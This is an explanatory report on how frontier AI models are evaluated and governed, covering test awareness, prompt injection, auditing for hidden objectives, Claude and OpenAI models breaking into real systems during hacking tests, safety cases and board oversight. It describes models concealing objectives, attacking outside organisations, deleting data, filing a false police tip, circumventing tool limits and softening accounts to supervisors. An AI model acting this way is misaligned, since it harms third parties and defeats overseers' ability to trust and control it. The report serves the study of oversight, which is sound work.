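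If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the trials it fails to recognise are informative. Suppose it completes 1,000 trials without misbehaving but recognises 52% of them as tests, the share of samples in which GPT-5.5 showed signs of test awareness in Apollo's 2026 test. That leaves 480 informative trials and raises the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate from 0.3% to about 0.6%. The correction is modest, but it requires counting the recognised trials, which is difficult because a model can notice a test without writing anything about it.

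*Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, a 2026 follow-up by OpenAI and Apollo researchers, suggests that it will get harder to count how often models suspect a test. The researchers define metagaming as reasoning about how a task will be scored or supervised, which includes more than suspecting a test. They found that it emerged during a frontier training run without training on alignment tests, and that models could express less of it in words as training went on. If a new model writes about being tested less than its predecessor did, its metagaming may therefore have become less visible rather than less common.

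### Red-teaming

Red-teamers need access to the system that users will get, with its filters on, and enough time to learn from each failed attempt. They often test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will follow them.

A successful attack is strong evidence because anyone with the text of the attack and the same version of the model can try it again, and a few attempts will usually show whether it works. Companies rarely publish their most serious attacks, though, because criminals could repeat them too.

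An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret than a successful one. The 3/n bound does not apply, because red-teamers choose their attempts rather than sampling them at random. Attackers can also keep trying. A success rate of 0.3% is consistent with 1,000 clean trials, but at that rate someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company. The model scored between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding and computer-use safety tests. An external benchmark allows fair comparisons between models, but it is weaker evidence than a long search by people who know the model and can invent new attacks.

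### Interpretability and the auditing game

To study a model's internals, researchers need its weights, or at least its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text). A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to break these numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. They can then strengthen or suppress the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests, and found that misbehaviour sometimes increased. Such an experiment gives better evidence of what features do than their labels alone.

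Testing whether such tools can find a hidden problem is hard because nobody knows which hidden problems a normal model has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore created a problem themselves. They trained a model on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, and it had also learned not to admit this aim.

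Four teams who knew nothing about how a model had been trained had three days to work out what was wrong with it. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

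This is some of the clearest evidence that access affects what an auditor can find. But it comes from a single experiment with one team in the restricted group, and that team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The task was also easier than a real audit in one important respect, because the training data included documents that described the behaviour the teams were looking for. A company that had created a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents.

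Later work automated the auditing game. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent with auditing tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) provided 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties, which the models did not disclose when asked. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the investigating agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and needed no view of the model's internals. Full access can reveal things that prompting cannot, as the first game suggested, but only if the investigator knows how to use it. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations, so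 the first game may have overstated its auditors' ability.

### Combining the evidence in an alignment assessment

In an alignment assessment, staff combine these kinds of evidence to judge the model as a whole. The assessment of Mythos Preview covered pilot use inside Anthropic, cheating during training, an automated audit of behaviour, tests by outsiders, and closer studies of subjects such as honesty and destructive actions. No formula combines these results, so an outsider could repeat the audit and still disagree about how much a few alarming transcripts should matter when the average level of bad behaviour is low.

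Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and announced that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was later found to have caused the most serious of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The incidents happened during hacking exercises of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so the company may already have had the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident when it published the assessment.

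### How Anthropic investigated its own incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its staff had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

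The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting material for METR's independent investigation, and found a fourth incident among them. The incident had gone unnoticed since January, and Anthropic found it partly because an outside group was about to investigate. Staff then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

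All four incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
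|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its assigned target shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
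| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account and acknowledged that it should not have based strong claims about what Claude believed only on what Claude said.

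Mythos 5 planned to plant malicious code in a package that the fictional target would install. It first had to register with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, so it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

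The investigators first checked whether the model could recognize evidence that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. It acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

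The researchers then edited the transcript and let the model continue. Stronger evidence of a real internet, placed just before the model committed to the plan, raised the share of responses mentioning that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

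These edits are the best evidence in the review, because they measure what the model did and don't depend on its explanation. One weakness, which Anthropic pointed out, is that the copies started from a transcript that already contained bad behaviour, and some may simply have continued it.

The interpretability evidence was weaker, and Anthropic treated it as only suggestive. The company used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, the tool produced a description indicating that the surroundings were real. But these descriptions can contain made-up content. Some other descriptions mentioned "building a justification for continuing", which could indicate dishonest reasoning or just accurately describe a text that argues for continuing.

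The internal research model first looked reassuring because it stopped on its own. But when staff reran it from the moment before it stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, a rate that a single transcript could not have revealed. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped. When staff told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

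Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and pursued their tasks recklessly, which it considered more severe cases of problems it already knew about. It found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. Most of these conclusions are well supported, but the finding about oversight deserves a little more doubt. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic reported this difference but called it small. It suggests that the model gave its supervisors a more comforting account, though that is not the same as hiding evidence.

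Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In the exercise it built afterwards, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning, as the model had. Other safeguards, including the filters on the public version, would have blocked it. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that these incidents created.

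Outsiders can check some of this evidence. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the reasoning and form their own opinion of it. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the model's internals, and they have to trust the search that found only four incidents. Claude models also did much of the searching and grading, and the staff could not check every result by hand.

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes to its monitoring and test environments. On 9 October the company reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to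 get around limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers could not ask most of them whether they agreed with its assessment.

In one case that became public in more detail, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. It had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty, according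 to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model should not have sent the form, but whoever designed the exercise had given it access to live pages and instructions to perform tasks there. CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

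AISI found a similar problem faster. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a hacking evaluation, and AISI published an incident report a week later. The model was again Mythos 5, but this time AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report, found that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's staff caught the problem by monitoring network traffic, a method that works regardless of what a model writes about its surroundings.

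## How findings reach a release decision, and who inside the company checks them

OpenAI has published enough about Astra, the model it slowed down in August 2026 because of its hacking ability, for outsiders to follow much of the path from test result to decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that it had seen some of those flaws in training, so they built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

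OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. When OpenAI last updated the framework, it explained that High models need adequate safeguards before release and that Critical models also need them during development. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might be Critical for hacking and began monitoring all use of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Because of this finding and the Hugging Face attack, it also paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were strong enough for release.

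Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the evidence before that announcement. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. In its two accounts of Astra, OpenAI did not say who made the decision, what the advisory group recommended or whether the board took part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these accounts whether the group asked for more testing and was overruled.

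### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

METR's early comparison of three companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that all three set conditions for halting development but expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. The companies have since become more specific. The table below lists the roles that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in 2025, and its last row includes changes from 2026.

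| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the risk assessments | AGI Safety Council, led by cofounder Shane Legg |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils of executives at Google DeepMind and Google |
| Who can overrule | Board of directors | Board of directors | Google's senior management |
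| Rules before release | Safeguards during development for Critical models; an alignment test before wide internal use of Astra | An alignment audit of the riskiest internal models, often after their use has begun | Safety case reviews for large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of applying its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, so the person who approved a model had also helped direct the research behind it. The 2025 version of the policy required Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell the board of any decision to proceed, and show it the evidence, before going ahead.

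The officer has more discretion over internal deployment. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets from the company's safety roadmap, states that the officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the alignment audit is complete. Staff must then finish the audit and seek a second approval within "a reasonable period of time". Allowing early use makes some sense, because an audit takes time and limited use by the company's own engineers produces evidence that no test can. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell when a reasonable period has run out, and an audit that ends after weeks of internal use can't prevent anything that happened during those weeks. Anthropic promised to examine these decisions in its periodic Risk Reports. In October 2026 it retired the roadmap goal that contained the rule and said it would publish more about its thinking later.

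OpenAI's coverage of internal use is uneven. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to released models, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. It sets out three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. For models within the framework's scope, the company must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that justification fail. This is useful because it gives a later checker something definite to test.

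Anthropic's four break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face all happened during internal testing, before any decision about release. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing their models. In response, OpenAI has set separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI says Astra had to pass a new mandatory alignment test before broader internal deployment. The company also plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

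### Safety cases

The most demanding document staff can give a decision-maker is a safety case. Its author makes a claim about a system, presents evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Many authors also list defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate the argument if justified. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers and hospitals now use it too.

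*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that the claim must concern a particular operational context, since a model that is safe enough as a chatbot may not be safe enough with access to a company's servers. Whoever writes the case also has to decide where the system ends. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that if the boundary is too narrow, the case will miss risks for which the company is responsible, and if it is too wide, the company will have to answer for things it cannot control. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not work out where its boundary lay.

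*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. A company can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted although it is able to do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. DeepMind's case relied on the first argument, as does *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), a template for hacking risks written at the UK institute. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about hacking by Astra, because its own tests showed that the model can hack. It needs good evidence of control or trustworthiness, which is harder to get.

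OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring staff to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and sorted its early guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

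A short case for resuming a paused run could draw on these guidelines and on the evidence OpenAI published about Astra. It might claim that continuing the run carries an acceptably low risk of the model breaking into an outside system, because a break-in would happen only if the model tried, staff didn't stop it in time, and the isolated environment had a security flaw.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
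|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries | Astra never attacked planted targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time | Astra may have recognised the test, and more training may change its behaviour |
| Staff would stop it | Monitors check tool use during training and page staff about serious alarms | The model may do the damage before staff respond, or hide its intentions from the monitors |
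| The environment would hold | Engineers designed it so that one breach does not open the internet, and test it with simulated attacks | A model that can find unknown flaws may find one that the testers missed |

The case would also have to state who investigates an incident and what they must establish before the run can resume.

Each piece of evidence is weaker than it first looks. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of trials behind Astra's clean result, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. OpenAI reported that in simulations of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Those flags cover more than hacking, but a fall by half is much less impressive than a fall from 56% to zero. OpenAI's system card also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of the alignment results.

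The monitors are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The process may therefore take an hour, and Mythos 5's malicious package reached fifteen machines in less time.

The argument also depends on how the three failures are related. Suppose that a model attempts a break-in once in 1,000 tasks, staff fail to stop one attempt in ten, and the environment fails in one of every hundred attempts that remain. Multiplying these gives

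0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one break-in per million tasks. A run of ten million tasks would produce about ten. But the attempts that get past the monitors may be the most skilful ones, and those are also the likeliest to find a hole in the environment. If the environment fails in half of them, the rate rises to one in 20,000, and the same run would produce about 500 break-ins. A company that tests each safeguard separately will not discover this, so the safety case needs some evidence about how they fail together.

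A reviewer would also look for ordinary reasoning errors. The Frontier Model Forum lists several found in such documents: treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignoring contrary results, relying on untested assumptions, and underestimating what an attacker can do with simple techniques. It adds that documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

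Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases will hold back a dangerous model. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers will have to rely on judgement without a principled basis and, with the company under heavy pressure to continue, will probably approve the model. Westover also objects that a check before deployment comes too late. OpenAI's proposal partly meets that objection because it applies to training. But the company restarted its largest run a month before publishing the guidelines, and its announcement of the restart contained no safety case.

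Safety cases have been approved before without being properly checked. In 2006 a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the danger because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The independent adviser had endorsed the work without reading the contractor's reports. Safety cases are still worth writing, but they need reviewers who want to find errors. The reviewers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could challenge DeepMind's premise about stealth only because DeepMind had written it down.

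### Why builders need someone else to test their work

The people who build a safeguard understand it best and should test it first, but they tend to test it against the failures they had in mind when they designed it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and frontier training runs. It did not monitor all of the other runs in which a model could use tools. The attack began in an evaluation, which fell outside those two categories. A colleague who had not helped design the monitors might have started by asking which tool-using runs had no monitor.

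Builders also have more to lose from a bad result, because it means their own work has failed and perhaps that they will delay a launch.

A company can reduce these problems by comparing its own tests with those of outsiders. Anthropic pays members of the public who find ways around its filters on biological weapons, and in 2026 it built an automated system to do the same job. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in one. It took one to two days, while the public had taken weeks or months. Anthropic built both the filters and the automated system and judged the results itself, but the human submissions gave it a standard that its staff had not created. The comparison covers only eight questions, and outsiders might think of others.

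Anthropic has also stopped routinely running a separate internal check that examined a sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with its constitution, the published document that describes how Claude should behave. It stopped because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught. A later rerun also found nothing. The check may well have been redundant, but Anthropic had designed it to find problems that Claude itself could detect. If the existing reviews also relied on Claude, both could have missed the same faults. Planting a few known faults in the data would have been a better test of whether the check was worth keeping.

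Banks have separated these jobs for much longer. Traders and lenders take risks and are responsible for controlling them. A risk department sets limits and checks that traders and lenders keep to them, and internal auditors examine both groups and report to a committee of the board. Banks also separate these roles for the mathematical models they use for pricing and risk. In 2011, US regulators told banks that the people validating a model should generally have no role in building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. The regulators added that reviewers' ability to challenge a model effectively depends on their incentives, competence and influence.

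Reviewers who are separate from the team they check can still yield to pressure from it. In early 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve a new way of measuring the unit's risk. The reviewers had their own office and a separate job, but not enough influence to insist on more time. JPMorgan's own investigation later found some evidence that they had hurried because of the pressure and might have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws. The model understated the risk, and the unit lost about $6 billion that year.

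Some industries also have a government inspector on site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US regulation, notes that the Pentagon stations its own staff in weapons factories to watch the work.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

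- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

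This closely resembles the arrangement in banks. It also covers training, which the companies' own frameworks have been slow to do.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

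The Accord leaves its most important terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who is qualified to carry out an outside assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope, and publish a favourable report that customers would take for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

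An alignment team can belong to more than one of these layers. Its researchers run internal controls when they train a model to be honest or build a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and they do the internal checking team's work when they audit the finished model. Evan Hubinger's stress-testing group at Anthropic is closest to a proper checking team.

At OpenAI, Mia Glaese oversees both the people who try to make models behave and the people who judge whether they succeeded. Even if the two groups share no staff, a disappointing audit reflects badly on their manager's own work. The Accord calls for the outside auditor and the board committee to be independent, but describes the checking team only as internal, so OpenAI could say this arrangement complies.

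Staff who monitor released models can provide another check because they see failures that earlier tests missed. According to OpenAI (2025), the company's platform safety teams monitored models in use in 2025, enforced its rules, and passed what they learned back to the teams that develop safeguards. This makes them useful critics of those teams, but somebody else needs to check the controls they run themselves.

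### How independent is a board committee?

If the people running the controls and the people checking them answer to the same executives, a board committee may be the only body inside the company that can overrule those executives. OpenAI has had one, the Safety and Security Committee, since May 2024. Sam Altman sat on it until that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. OpenAI promised to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models and gave it the power, with the full board, to delay a release.

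On paper, this arrangement is fairly strong. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee belonged to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Kolter sat only on the foundation's board but could observe meetings of the company's board. The other foundation directors, including Altman, sat on both boards at the time. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

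There is much less evidence of what the committee does. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until staff had dealt with a problem. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee has a modest role in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to that document, and the company presents the important ones to the committee "for oversight". That wording does not require the committee's approval.

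OpenAI's committee gets its briefings from the executives whose decisions it oversees. As Basu notes, The New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings never reached the committee, its independence from management was of little use, and if they did, it matters what the committee asked the executives to do.

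A board's formal power may also fail when the board uses it against a popular chief executive. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and a staff revolt brought him back. A committee that delayed a valuable model would probably face less resistance, but its members know that most of the directors who fired Altman lost their board seats.

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees would hold no shares and would choose a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. This gives people with no financial stake some influence over a board that includes Amodei. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company also had to send any decision to proceed to the trustees, among others, before acting on it. But the trustees' main power is to appoint and remove directors. The prospect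 of being replaced would discourage a board from approving a reckless release, but if the board approved one anyway, the trustees probably couldn't replace it in time to stop the release. Anthropic's rules also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The Accord partly remedies the dependence on executives, because the committee is also supposed to receive reports from the internal checkers and the outside auditor. This will help only if the reports reach the committee without an executive editing them first, and if the committee has staff who can understand them. A director who reads that a model made no attempts to attack planted targets needs someone to ask how many trials there were and whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

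## What outside evaluators can establish at each level of access

How much a board committee can learn from an outside auditor depends on what the company let the auditor examine. Finding no sign of deception after months with the training logs is much stronger evidence than finding none after a week with the public model, but a one-line conclusion would look the same in both cases.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes three things that evaluators need from a company: access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access can be black-box (evaluators send prompts and read the outputs), grey-box (they also get a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it) or white-box (they can examine and alter the internals freely). A company can provide a lot of one and little of another, and the three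 are poor substitutes for each other. For example, an evaluator who had read all the training data but could only send prompts would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

### Testing a model from the outside

Evaluators with access only to the public product can test a claim that it always refuses a certain kind of request, because one counterexample disproves the claim. They can't test a claim about what the model is able to do, because if it fails to produce a working cyberattack, the cause may be a filter, its training or a lack of skill, and query limits may leave too few trials to tell which. Evaluators who have to wait for the public product also start too late to influence its release.

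A version without safeguards removes much of this ambiguity. Evaluators can test a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and they can measure how much the filters contribute by switching them on and off. But because a helpful-only model is trained differently from the one people use, its answers are poor evidence of whether the released model lies or cheats, though they are good evidence of what someone could get if the safeguards failed.

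If evaluators can also read the model's raw written reasoning, they can test a claim that a low score reflects inability by checking whether the model tried and failed or decided not to try, and whether it mentioned being tested. They still can't establish that the reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its answer, because the company could have trained the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, as in Apollo Research's example.

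In all these tests, evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on how good they are at finding revealing ones.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Few outsiders are better at testing a company's models than a rival's alignment staff. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so the tests could run.

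In OpenAI's scheming tests, its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour. In tests of hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact, the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, and their accuracy was still low when they answered. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more. Which behaviour is safer depends on whether a user would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

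Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models Anthropic tested, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests for detailed drug synthesis instructions. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

VentureBeat summarised the two sets of results as showing that reasoning models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 are easier to misuse. But in OpenAI's detailed results, the Claude models did better on one jailbreak test with reasoning switched off, and so did Opus 4 on the scheming tests.

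The exercise was useful mainly because the two companies had written their tests separately. Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models resembled what OpenAI had found internally, and agreement between different tests is stronger evidence than agreement between repeats of the same test. Anthropic also tested behaviour that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

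Comparisons between the companies' models are much less reliable. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its red-teamers had devised to make particular models disobey their instructions. The Claude models slightly outperformed o3, but the red-teamers had tuned the attacks to the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, and different attacks might have worked better on Claude. In another test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI's staff accounted for errors by the automatic grader. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions.

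Even very skilled testers could learn nothing from this exercise about how the other company had trained its models or was using them internally. The results also became outdated quickly, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published them on 27 August.

### Checkpoints, weights and training records

With access to earlier checkpoints, evaluators can test a claim that a bad tendency never appeared during training. If deception shows up in one checkpoint but not in a later one, they won't know whether training removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it.

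Grey-box access can make rare behaviour much easier to find. Before a model writes each token, a word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Suppose that a model starts a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90

An evaluator who could read the model's output probabilities might need only one query to find the problem. This works best when a few known words identify the harmful answer. It helps much less with an agent that goes wrong after hours of work in ways nobody predicted.

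Grey-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. The UK institute's experiments showed that fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to sandbag, which means hiding an ability by underperforming.

Evaluators who have a model's weights can test a claim that it has no hidden objective, using the tools that three of the four teams had in Anthropic's auditing game. They could not learn from the weights alone which tools and permissions the model has inside the company, or even whether the company is using that model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could check whether it is in use by comparing statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models.

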